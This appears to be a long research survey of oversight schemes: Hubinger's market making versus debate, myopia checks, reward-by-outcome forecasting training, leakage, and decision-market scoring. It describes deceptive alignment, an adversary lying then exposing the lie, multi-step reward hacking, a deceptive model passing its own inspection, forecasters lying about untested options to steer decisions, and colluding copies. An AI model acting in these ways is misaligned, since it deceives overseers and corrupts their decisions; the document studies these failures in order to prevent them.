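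The adversary argues for the coating, then against it, then for it again, each time choosing the direction in which it can move the prediction further. A debate would instead use two models, each arguing one side.

All four losses push the predictor toward 0.70, including the loss for its opening number. A predictor that has seen many such cases should therefore open at about 0.70, before the adversary writes anything. When it reads about the laboratory tests, it should expect the objection about temperature and the reply to it, and keep its prediction at about 0.70. The adversary then earns nothing for its old texts and has to look for an argument that the predictor hasn't allowed for. If no such argument exists, the opening number already reflects everything the adversary could say, though training may not settle there.

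### Why a stable price should include every argument

The scheme's name comes from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A share's price is roughly the market's probability for the event. Hubinger asks how much a trader could earn if she could also change that probability.

Let the price be p, and suppose she can take an action that changes the true probability to p′. She has a budget of b dollars, too small to move the price. If p′ is above p, she buys b/p shares of yes before she acts. If it is below, she buys b/(1 − p) shares of no. Her expected profit is

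b(p′/p − 1) if p′ > p, and

b((1 − p′)/(1 − p) − 1) if p′ < p.

A trader with $100 can buy 200 shares at a price of 0.50. If she then takes an action that raises the outcome's probability to 0.90, each share is worth 90 cents, and she earns $80 on average.

Her profit grows with the distance between p′ and p, which is why the adversary's reward is a distance. The match isn't exact, because her profit also depends on the direction of the move. At a price of 0.80, raising the probability to 0.90 earns $12.50, while lowering it to 0.70 earns $50, because shares of no are cheaper than shares of yes. Market making rewards a move of 0.1 equally in either direction.

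Suppose the price stays at 0.50 although many people are free to act and trade in this way. If one of them could raise the probability to 0.90, she would buy shares and then do it. Traders who expected this would buy first, so the price would rise before she acted. A price that stays at 0.50 therefore suggests that nobody has a profitable action left. It approximates what the probability would be after every such action, including those that nobody has taken.

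Market making replaces the event with the judge's final belief and the actions with arguments. A stable prediction then estimates what the judge would believe once no further argument could change her mind. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, a philosophical term for the point where a person's beliefs no longer need revising in light of one another.

Hubinger's best argument for preferring market making to debate is that a debate shows the judge only the two positions the debaters chose. If an engine might have failed for any of five reasons, a debate between the two most persuasive explanations may never mention the right one. In market making, the adversary can raise all five, and it earns a reward for each one the predictor has underrated. Hubinger thinks the result should be closer to what the judge would believe on full reflection.

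This argument depends heavily on how well the adversary searches. A price is stable when the adversary can't find a way to move it, which may only mean that the adversary isn't very good. The argument also covers only one move at a time. If two facts would change the judge's mind together but neither would alone, the adversary has to put both into one text, because it gets no reward for a text that only makes the next one more effective.

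Hubinger also accepts that in market making, as in debate, some false arguments may persuade a judge more than any true one. The predictor would then correctly forecast a false belief.

### Why the adversary must be myopic

If an adversary moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, it earns 0.4. If it moves the prediction to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again, it earns 0.4 three times, or 1.2. The judge ends with the same belief either way. An adversary that maximized its total reward would therefore hold back good arguments, or make bad ones to refute later.

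Under Hanson's market scoring rule, the payments telescope, so the same zigzag earns no more than a single move to the same endpoint. Once the question resolves, any move away from the outcome loses money. The adversary is instead paid for the distance of each move, whatever its direction, so its payments can only add up.

Hubinger's solution is to require a myopic adversary, one that doesn't optimize for rewards in later rounds. In the first round of the example, it therefore has no reason to hold back a favorable fact, and should put everything that favors the coating into its first text. It will still leave out the objections, but in the next round they become the best way to move the prediction, so it should present them all together.

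Market making has a precursor with the same difficulty. In "How to buy a truth from a liar", Katja Grace proposed getting true information from a liar by paying whenever the liar's information changes your mind. The hope is that once you believe the truth, the liar can't change your mind again. Paul Christiano examined the idea and, according to Hubinger, abandoned it as untenable because a liar who thinks ahead will split the information into ever smaller pieces to collect more money.

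Small pieces of evidence earn the seller more because they rarely all point the same way, and the seller gets paid for movement in both directions. When they do all point the same way, splitting the evidence makes no difference, since four steps of 0.1 from 0.5 to 0.9 earn the same 0.4 as one jump. Suppose the seller could settle a question completely, and the buyer starts at 0.5. Settling it at once moves her to 0 or 1 and earns 0.5.

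Now suppose the seller releases the same evidence in pieces that each move her belief by 0.05. If she updates correctly, each piece is as likely to move her up as down, since otherwise she should have moved already. Her belief then follows a random walk, and by a standard result it takes 100 pieces on average to reach 0 or 1. The seller earns an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5, ten times as much as before. If each piece moves her by 0.01, it takes 2,500 pieces on average, and the seller earns 25.

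This is a serious objection to paying people for the truth, because people think ahead. Hubinger replies that a developer has some control over whether a model thinks ahead, and that the need for myopia is "more of a feature than a bug".

### Checking for myopia

Hubinger counts the need for myopia as a feature because most other ways of training advanced models also need some form of it. A model that cares about what happens after training might behave well until its developers deploy it and then pursue something else, which is known as deceptive alignment. A model that cares only about the current episode (one complete run of a task) has no reason to do this.

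Debate needs this kind of myopia too. Each debater should try to win the present debate and not care about later ones. But a debate has several turns, and a good debater plans across them. An inspector would have to establish that the model's planning stops at the end of the debate, which Hubinger thinks would be very difficult.

Market making needs neither model to plan beyond the current step, so an inspector would only have to find out whether a model plans over several steps at all. Similarly, it should be easier to tell whether a chess program looks ahead than whether it looks 40 or 41 moves ahead. Hubinger considers this the largest advantage of market making over debate in preventing deceptive models.

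The argument works better for the predictor than for the adversary. On a yes-or-no question, the predictor outputs only one number, so it has little to plan. The adversary writes a whole text at each step, and writing a persuasive text takes planning from one sentence to the next. An inspector would have to allow that planning but forbid planning for the next round, which again means finding where the planning stops. However, the predictor is the model that people will use, so it is more important to check.

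Even a predictor isn't automatically myopic. Its prediction can affect the outcome, for instance if the judge sees the number and defers to it. A predictor that planned ahead could then pick whichever number was easiest to make true. Hubinger wants the predictor to act as though nobody would read its prediction.

To enforce myopia, Hubinger would add a penalty to each model's loss. The predictor gets access to the model under inspection and estimates whether the judge would conclude, after hearing every argument, that the model is myopic. The penalty is larger when the predictor considers that conclusion less likely. Trainers would include many such questions in training so that the predictor's ability to inspect models improves along with its other abilities.

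The obvious weakness is that the predictor also inspects itself. If it had already become deceptive, it could report no problems. Hubinger hopes that the penalty will catch planning as it begins to appear, before the model can hide it. The 2020 proposal contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether this would work.

More recent research has also explored training for short horizons. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind explained one such method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The model learns to do well at each step, and whoever approves the step looks further ahead. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes several steps to earn a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Market making addresses a different problem, but a swinging adversary is a good example of multi-step reward hacking.

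### Catching lies

In the scheme described so far, the adversary could make false statements. In the pipe example, it might invent the temperature records. Hubinger borrows a remedy from debate, where opponents can question saved copies of each other.

In each round, the adversary can question the copy of itself that wrote the previous text to look for contradictions, or use transparency tools to examine that copy's internal workings. If the copy knew the records didn't exist, the adversary can show this to the judge, who should then ignore them.

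Suppose the invented records moved the prediction from 0.35 to 0.70, and exposing them moves it back to 0.35. The adversary earns 0.35 for telling the lie and another 0.35 for exposing it. Exposure alone therefore doesn't make lying unprofitable, and an adversary that planned ahead would tell the lie and then expose it.

The predictor should remove the reward for lying, because it has to forecast what the judge will believe at the end, after the adversary has exposed the lie. Once the predictor learns that the adversary always exposes lies of this kind, its forecast should no longer change when it reads one, so the lie earns no reward. This works only if the adversary detects lies reliably and the predictor has learned that it does. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) treats market making as a variant of debate and suggests that, because the two are so similar, other techniques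 that improve debate could also improve market making.

### Questions without a yes or no

A yes-or-no answer is of limited use without an explanation, especially as the predictor will sometimes be wrong, so Hubinger extends the scheme to open questions. The predictor gives a probability to every answer the judge might write, as a language model already does. The adversary looks for texts that would change this distribution the most, and at the end the judge writes an answer in her own words.

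A predictor asked why a bakery's bread has stopped rising might give 50% probability to answers that blame the yeast, 30% to answers that blame the oven and 20% to answers that blame the flour. If the adversary can show that the oven thermostat is faulty, most of the probability should move to the answers that blame the oven. Once the predictor is trained, a user samples an answer from its distribution. The answer is the kind of text the judge would have written after hearing every argument, and it can include her reasons.

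The predicted reasons supply some of the information that a bare probability leaves out. But they are a forecast of what the judge would say, and may not reflect how the predictor reached its answer.

### Paying for what an argument turned out to be worth

Rewarding arguments by how far they move the prediction gives a misleading argument the same reward as a useful one that moves it equally far. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, reward improvement instead, and the judge decides at the end what counted as an improvement. They present their marginal value mechanism as a generalization of market making to decisions of any kind.

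The judge has a decision to make, and copies of one model take turns to give her information. After each piece, she notes what she would decide if she had to stop there. The process ends when the next copy expects to earn less by adding something than by adding nothing. The judge then looks back with all the information she has received. She estimates how much better each piece made her decision than it was just before, and subtracts the price of that piece. The result is the reward for the copy that supplied it:

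Rₙ = E[U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁) − price of piece n | all the information received].

Here xₙ is the decision she would have made after n pieces, and U is how good that decision really is.

If the decision is to state a probability and U is the log score, this becomes a market scoring rule with the judge's final belief in place of the resolved outcome. In the pipe coating example, suppose that the engineer's own belief moved from 0.50 to 0.80, 0.35 and then 0.70 as she read the texts, and that the prices are zero. Scored against her final belief of 0.70, the laboratory tests earn 0.054, the objection about temperature loses 0.225, and the reply to it earns 0.253. Under market making, the objection earned the most, 0.45.

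These rewards add up to 0.082, which is the improvement from predicting 0.50 to predicting 0.70. Zigzagging between 0.5 and 0.9 no longer increases the total reward either, because the moves earn 0.368, lose 0.368 and earn 0.368 again.

#### Two facts and a half-truth

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use an example to show why the judge has to wait until the end to assign rewards. An event has a probability of 0.1. A first fact raises this to 0.4, and a second fact, added to the first, lowers it to 0.2. The same could happen with an infection that one patient in ten has. A positive test raises the chance to 40%, but learning that the patient was recently vaccinated, which can also cause a positive test, lowers it to 20%.

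Suppose a seller of information knows both facts, and the buyer pays according to how much her log score seems to have improved as soon as she reads what the seller discloses. If the event happens, the first fact alone improves her score by ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.386, while both facts together improve it by only ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. The expected improvements, calculated from the buyer's new belief in each case, are 0.311 and 0.044. By either measure, the seller earns more by not mentioning the vaccination.

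The marginal value mechanism removes this incentive, provided that information is easy to obtain. If the first copy reveals only the test result, the second can reveal the vaccination and earn 0.092 for moving the judge's forecast from 0.4 to 0.2. Measured against the final forecast of 0.2, the test result alone made the judge's forecast worse, so the first copy loses 0.047. It would have earned 0.044 by revealing both facts at the start.

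The number of copies has to be open-ended for this to work. The copies aren't playing a zero-sum game, so a fixed group could agree to hide the vaccination and share 0.311 instead of 0.044. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh rely on the possibility that another copy will always enter and break the agreement. But every copy is the same model, so the newcomer might not break it.

#### What the copies do in equilibrium

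Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh then work out what happens if every copy makes its best move, given how later copies would respond. They say that a new piece of information extends the earlier ones if a judge who has just read it would think it worth at least its price. An opening statement is inextensible if nothing extends it, or if every piece that extends it can itself be extended so that the resulting three pieces are inextensible. Roughly, this means that every objection that seems worthwhile has an answer that holds up. The idea comes from debate, where the first debater does best to give an argument that nobody can refute.

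They prove that in equilibrium the first copy makes an inextensible statement and later copies add nothing. If several such statements exist, the first copy picks the one the judge would value most if they read it alone. In the medical example, the first copy reports the test result and the vaccination together.

So the judge should end up reading one statement, and the possibility of objections has the same effect as actual objections. The stable price in market making has the same property. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the statement is the best one the model could have made. Ideally, the model would choose the information that is most valuable given everything it knows, but the equilibrium selects for information that looks valuable to the judge and holds up against objections.

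#### A truth that costs too much to defend

These can differ, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show with a counterexample. The judge must choose between options 0 and 1, and at first she thinks 0 is better. A first piece of information indicates that 1 is better, a second refutes the first, and a third refutes the second. Given all the information the model has, option 1 is better, and choosing correctly is worth 1. The first two pieces cost little, but the third costs 100.

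The first copy would help the judge most by revealing the first piece, which would lead her to choose option 1. But the second copy would then refute it and gain almost 1. The third copy could lead the judge back to option 1, but it would gain 1 and lose 100, so it would stay silent. The judge would return to option 0 and conclude that the first piece had made her decision worse, so the first copy would lose 1. Knowing this, the first copy says nothing, and the judge picks the wrong option.

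The model is in a position much like that of an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument. It has the right answer, but an objection that is easy to make is enough to defeat it, because answering the objection takes more work than the question justifies.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the correct information. They haven't proved it yet, and the limit wouldn't help much in their own example, where the defense costs 100 and the judge loses 1. It would allow a loss a hundred times as large.

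## The case for rewarding predictions of what happens

In the last example, the model withheld the right answer because defending it wasn't worthwhile. With outcome scoring, the model doesn't have to defend its answer. It assigns option 1 a 90% chance of turning out well, and the judge waits to see whether it does.

The judge still has to write the question and look up the answer, but she doesn't have to follow any reasoning. This matters most when the model has information she lacks. A model that assigns a 90% probability to a plan being safe, but predicts that the judge will end up at 30%, no longer has a reason to report 30%. When it is scored on what happens, its expected log score is −0.325 for reporting 90% and −1.119 for reporting 30%. It does best by reporting its own probability, whether that comes from a proof, a pattern in ten thousand earlier plans or something nobody can put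 into words. Persuading the judge doesn't raise the score, because it doesn't change whether the plan is safe.

The disadvantage is that outcome scoring is noisy, so it needs a great many questions. Suppose the chance of rain in Bergen is 80% every day, and one model always forecasts 80% while another always forecasts 60%. The worse model gets the better score on dry days. Its Brier score is worse by only 0.04 a day on average, and it takes 64 days of independent forecasts before that gap is twice its standard error. A single outcome can also reward bad reasoning. If an unlikely event happens, the trainers reinforce whatever reasoning gave it a high probability, a danger that the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls outcome-rationalizing reasoning.

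### The training loop

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model in this way. Their procedure, slightly simplified, goes like this:

1. Collect questions with fixed dates and a rule for deciding the answer. Turtel and colleagues took 10,000 yes-or-no contracts from the prediction market Polymarket.
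2. For each question, pick a random prediction date between its opening and its scheduled close.
3. Give the model the question and news headlines from before that date.
4. Let the model reason and state a probability. Do this several times, so that there are several answers to compare.
5. Find out what happened. If the question is still open, this means waiting. If it has closed, the trainers look up the recorded outcome.
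6. Give each answer its negative Brier score. An answer without a readable probability gets −1, the worst possible score.
7. Adjust the model so that the better answers become more likely, then move on to the next question in date order.

Most of the human work goes into the first step. A typical question from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, is whether OpenAI will file an initial registration statement with the US securities regulator before March 15, 2026. The question specifies a document, an agency and a date, so any two people who check will agree. If the question were whether OpenAI will be ready to go public, somebody would have to judge the answer, and the scheme would lose its main advantage.

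### A bias toward certainty

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division does little harm for mathematics problems, but it removes the honesty guarantee for forecasts.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the true chance of the event is 80%. The table shows how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from each answer.

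| Forecast | Push if the event happens | Push if it doesn't | Average push | Average push after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 | −0.94 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 | −0.11 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 | +0.42 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 | +0.64 |

The division shifts the strongest average push from the true probability to 0.9. When the event doesn't happen, the four scores lie far apart, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence much more than it shrinks the reward.

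Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the general result in *AlphaBet*. For a large group of answers, training pushes forecasts toward distorted probabilities. Each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. In the example, this turns 80% into 92%. Depending on how the scores spread, the distortion can also make forecasts less extreme, but in their experiments it made them too extreme.

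Turtel and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. After training with ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. It once gave a probability of 1 "unless I'm missing something". When they dropped the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model began to produce gibberish and to switch between English and Chinese. They added penalties for both, and for answers without an explanation. So even this scheme rewarded the model for giving reasons, though its probability was still scored against the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early as another remedy, since forecasts near 0% and 100% probably mean that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

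### Leaked answers

A model that has already read the result of an election can honestly give the winner a 99% chance and get a nearly perfect score. Its trainers will think it is an excellent forecaster, when they have only rewarded it for remembering. Any scheme that trains on past events faces this problem, which researchers call leakage, and the answer can reach the model in several ways.

The most obvious way outcomes can leak to the model is through the text it learned from before the forecasting training began. Ye and colleagues avoided this by choosing a model released on July 28, 2025 and training it only on events after that date. Their model also searched for its own evidence, so they built an archive of news articles and limited each search to articles available by the forecast date.

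Dates on articles can be wrong, however. A page published in March and updated in May may still carry its March date. Turtel and colleagues asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to look for headlines that contained information nobody should have had at the time, and they removed the affected questions from their test.

The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. Suppose that in June a researcher collects every resolved question of the form "Will this minister resign before December?" Only the questions about ministers who have already resigned will have resolved, so every answer in the collection is yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose original closing date had already passed, whatever the answer. Every prediction date in their test also came after the last training question had resolved.

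Repeating questions also causes leakage. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcome from the first. This restricts training, since trainers in other fields often reuse their data many times.

The safest guard is to train on questions that nobody can answer yet. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent searches for evidence on open questions, makes its forecasts and receives its Brier reward once the outcomes are known. Its forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training, with each day's version tested on the same 500 questions. But this kind of training has to wait for the events, which is a serious limit when they are more than a few days away.

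Leakage matters just as much when researchers measure a finished system. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The review *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* gives the system's Brier score as 0.108 and the superforecasters' as 0.111. However, the questions had already resolved when the system answered them, and its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. Even that small share could matter, because the gap between the two scores is also small. The developers also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters.

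### What training has achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on the 10,000 Polymarket questions, then added about 100,000 that a program had written. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions. Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.250.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
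| The trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. Training moved the model from about a third to about three fifths of the way between the accuracy of always saying 50% and the market's accuracy. The trained model beat o1, which Turtel and colleagues think is ten to a hundred times larger. The best model trained on only 10,000 questions scored 0.199. The later experiment both added questions and combined seven runs, so some of the improvement may come from combining runs.

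A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information the market lacks. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every test question, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance.

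Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events. They had it forecast most events several times, on different dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. They then tested it on two sets of questions about events from March to May 2026. Their Brier score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the scores above.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo (230 events) | FutureX (343 events) |
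|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| The same model with OpenForecaster training | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

On Forecast-Dojo, the untrained model was barely better than a forecaster who knew nothing. After training, it nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger commercial model, but was still well behind the market crowd. On average, it gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd did, up from about half before training.

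Training on several dates instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. OpenForecaster, an earlier method, gives the model a fixed set of articles during training. When Ye and colleagues tested the resulting model with a search tool, it made fewer searches than the untrained model and, on Forecast-Dojo, worse forecasts.

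Forecasting takes skill both in finding evidence and in turning it into a number. Ye and colleagues tested these skills separately by giving the articles that the trained and untrained models had found to various models that couldn't search. Every model forecast slightly better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both had the same articles, and by 0.035 when neither had any. So most of the gain came from making better use of what the model had read or already knew, a skill that a debater can find hard to show a judge.

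### Models against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that in late 2025 superforecasters led the best models on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of model progress. The institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026. By July it had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), which reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and so can't be answered by looking up a data series.

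The institute warned that it had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) raised the same objection, arguing that the models keep improving while the human baseline has not been updated. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for the fall.

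Another problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions. In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A forecaster who copied the price would have looked very good, so these questions may not separate skilled forecasters from those who copy the price carefully.

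Metaculus avoids both problems by having people and models forecast the same new questions and hiding the human forecasts from the models. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −1.25 against the professionals, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

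*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the newest comparison, reports a score of −0.26 for the bots, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The teams may still differ in skill, because variation between questions could hide a modest advantage for either side. The best individuals are still human, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot, down from nine in the spring.

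In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

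These tournaments are weaker evidence for outcome training than they seem, because many of the leading systems combine commercial models with elaborate search, and their builders did not necessarily train them on resolved questions. The results do show that models have a great deal of predictive knowledge, and that scoring forecasts against events can measure it without anyone checking the reasoning.

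They show this mostly for public events in the near future. The Metaculus spring questions resolved between January and May and covered topics such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries. All of Ye and colleagues' training questions came from Polymarket, and even their longest-range category of forecasts started at two weeks. In April, Good Judgment argued in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the benchmark's preliminary rankings covered only data series with quick feedback, where models have the largest advantage.

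Forecasts about AI itself have been poor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. One explanation is that good forecasters start from historical rates and adjust a little, which works badly when a field is changing quickly. These underestimates may also all be one mistake, since AI capabilities tend to rise together. Either way, an overseer would want to be careful about using such forecasts to supervise new AI systems.

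### Choosing between plans

An overseer who can't judge a plan can still ask what it will do. Suppose an AI system proposes two ways of moving a bank's records to a new database, and the overseer can't follow the code for either. She can ask a forecaster for the probability, under each plan, that any customer will report a missing transaction within two weeks. She picks the plan with the lower probability and scores its forecast two weeks later.

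Separate forecasts of lost transactions, an outage and a security breach answer part of the case for requiring arguments, because the overseer learns what might go wrong and can prepare for the most likely problem. She can hire someone to watch for a breach without knowing why one is likely. However, she has to think of the right consequences to ask about, and they have to show up somewhere she can check. For example, a plan that corrupts records nobody opens for years would get an excellent score.

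Each of these is a conditional forecast, which applies only if the overseer takes a particular action. Economists have studied this arrangement as a decision market. Traders forecast the result of each option, and the sponsor takes the option with the best forecast and scores only the forecasts for that option. The bank will never learn what plan B would have done, so nobody can score the forecast for it. A forecaster can therefore lie about plan B without penalty, and can gain by doing so.

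*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying, which falls to 20% with extra care. The hospital asks a model for both probabilities and picks the option with the lower one. If the model reports honestly, the patients get extra care, and its expected log score is −0.500. If it instead says that 95% will die with extra care, the hospital withholds the care, and the model is scored only on its honest forecast of 90% without it. Its expected score rises to −0.325, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. Seven more patients in every ten die, and the false forecast is never tested because no one gets the extra care.

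This doesn't depend on the log score. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if one forecaster informs the choice and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best choice. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it gives no extra points for survival. The hospital could reward the model for each patient who lives, but then it would have to put a value on every outcome, which is often very hard and is what the scoring rule was meant to avoid.

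### Sometimes choosing at random

One fix is to choose at random, giving every option some chance. Hudson credits Chen and colleagues (2011) with showing that this lets a decision maker get accurate conditional forecasts.

Random choice isn't enough by itself. Suppose the hospital follows the better forecast 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. The lie about extra care now gets a terrible score whenever the hospital happens to provide it, but this happens too rarely to outweigh the gain. To fix this, the hospital can divide each score by the probability of the option it took. If it takes option A with probability π and option B with probability 1 − π, and the forecasts for them have expected scores s(A) and s(B), the model expects

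π × s(A)/π + (1 − π) × s(B)/(1 − π) = s(A) + s(B).

The probabilities cancel, so the model can't improve its score by changing which option the hospital takes. It scores best by reporting its actual prediction for each option.

| How the hospital chooses and scores | Honest model | Model that says 95% die with extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the better forecast | −0.500 | −0.325 |
| Follows it 95% of the time | −0.492 | −0.429 |
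| The same, with each score divided by the option's probability | −0.825 | −2.732 |

At these rates, the repair would have the hospital withhold effective treatment from one patient in twenty by lottery, and 3.5 more patients in every hundred would die. A decision maker may be unable to commit to an option she thinks is terrible, and the guarantee fails if she secretly wouldn't carry it out. She could lower the probability to one in a thousand, but then she would have to multiply the rare scores by a thousand, and the model would see about one example of the bad option for every thousand decisions. Hudson points out that as the probability shrinks, the training data needed grows without limit. Random choice seems reasonable for two versions of a web page, but much less so for the risky plans that an overseer worries about most.

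### Two forecasters

Hudson's own solution uses two forecasters and lets the hospital take the best option every time. Each forecaster's score is its own log score minus the other's, so the two scores always add up to zero. For each option, the hospital uses whichever forecast is more favorable.

Suppose one model lies and says that 95% die with extra care, while the other says 20%. The hospital goes by the 20% and provides the care. The liar's score is −2.407 − (−0.500), or about −1.91, and the honest model earns 1.91. If both tell the same lie, the hospital withholds the care and both score zero. Either could then do better by telling the truth, so the shared lie isn't stable. Neither model gains from an easier prediction any longer, since it raises both log scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged.

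Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters, honesty is an equilibrium and the decision maker takes the best option in every equilibrium. In a toy environment, training on this kind of score improved forecast accuracy and decisions, and it removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one model's forecasts for untreated patients were much more accurate than the other's, it could win on average whenever the hospital withheld the care, which would again give it a stake in the hospital's decision. The argument also assumes that a forecaster will abandon a shared lie when doing so would raise its score, which is again less certain if both forecasters are copies of the same model.

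### What a conditional forecast tells the overseer

An honest conditional forecast can still mislead. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of predicting whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The honest answer might be yes, because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues. But someone deciding how to vote wants to know what the victory would cause. Similarly, if doctors give extra care mainly to patients who are already failing, a forecaster could correctly predict that many of them will die after receiving it, even though the care helps.

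Choosing at random also solves this problem, because a lottery doesn't depend on how sick the patient is. Without a lottery, the forecaster has to account for whatever else influences the choice. A model can do this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and changing only the decision, which would be far too much work for a person. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

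The evidence on conditional questions is much thinner than on ordinary ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and sometimes seemed not to understand the concept. The models have improved since then, but the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted still thought they were worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and expected the gap to close gradually. The institute is preparing a benchmark, and for causal forecasts it is using the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened.

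## Does predicting the judge settle on the true answer?

In market making, the predictor tries to match the judge's final belief rather than an outcome independent of belief, such as rainfall in Bergen, so its answers are only as good as that belief. The scheme works only if training settles on a belief that no further argument would change, and if that belief is usually true. Readers doubted both conditions in the comments under *AI safety via market making*. The most persistent was Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Hubinger answered most of Shah's objections, and one answer changed the scheme.

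### What the judge has to work out

A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. Each debater attacks the other's weakest point, so a short exchange can replace a tree of arguments too large for her to read in full. In market making, the judge has to reach the right answer herself, using arguments from an adversary she has no reason to trust.

In Shah's comparison, debate corresponds to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to NP. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with modest memory and unlimited time. NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check, such as a filled-in sudoku. Nobody knows a comparably short proof that a player can force a win in a complicated board game, because it would have to cover all the opponent's possible replies. Two debaters can settle such a question by playing a single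 sequence of moves.

His example was adding up a list of N numbers when each argument may mention only two numbers and their sum. Take the list 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6, 2, which adds up to 30. A dishonest debater says the total is 31 and has to split it, so it claims 17 for the first four numbers and 14 for the last four. The honest debater objects to the 14. The dishonest one splits that into 5 for the pair 1 and 4, and 9 for the pair 6 and 2. The honest debater objects to the 9, and the judge adds 6 and 2 herself and gets 8. The length of the transcript grows with the logarithm of N, so three splits are enough for eight numbers, ten for 1,024, and twenty for about a million.

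The adversary in market making can't use this shortcut. The judge can check that 17 + 13 = 30, but she has no reason to believe that the first four numbers add up to 17. She needs to see every addition to reach the total, seven for this list and 1,023 for a list of 1,024. Shah concluded that market making is less competitive than debate, because it can answer fewer questions if its transcripts are the same length and takes more of the judge's time to train if they are much longer.

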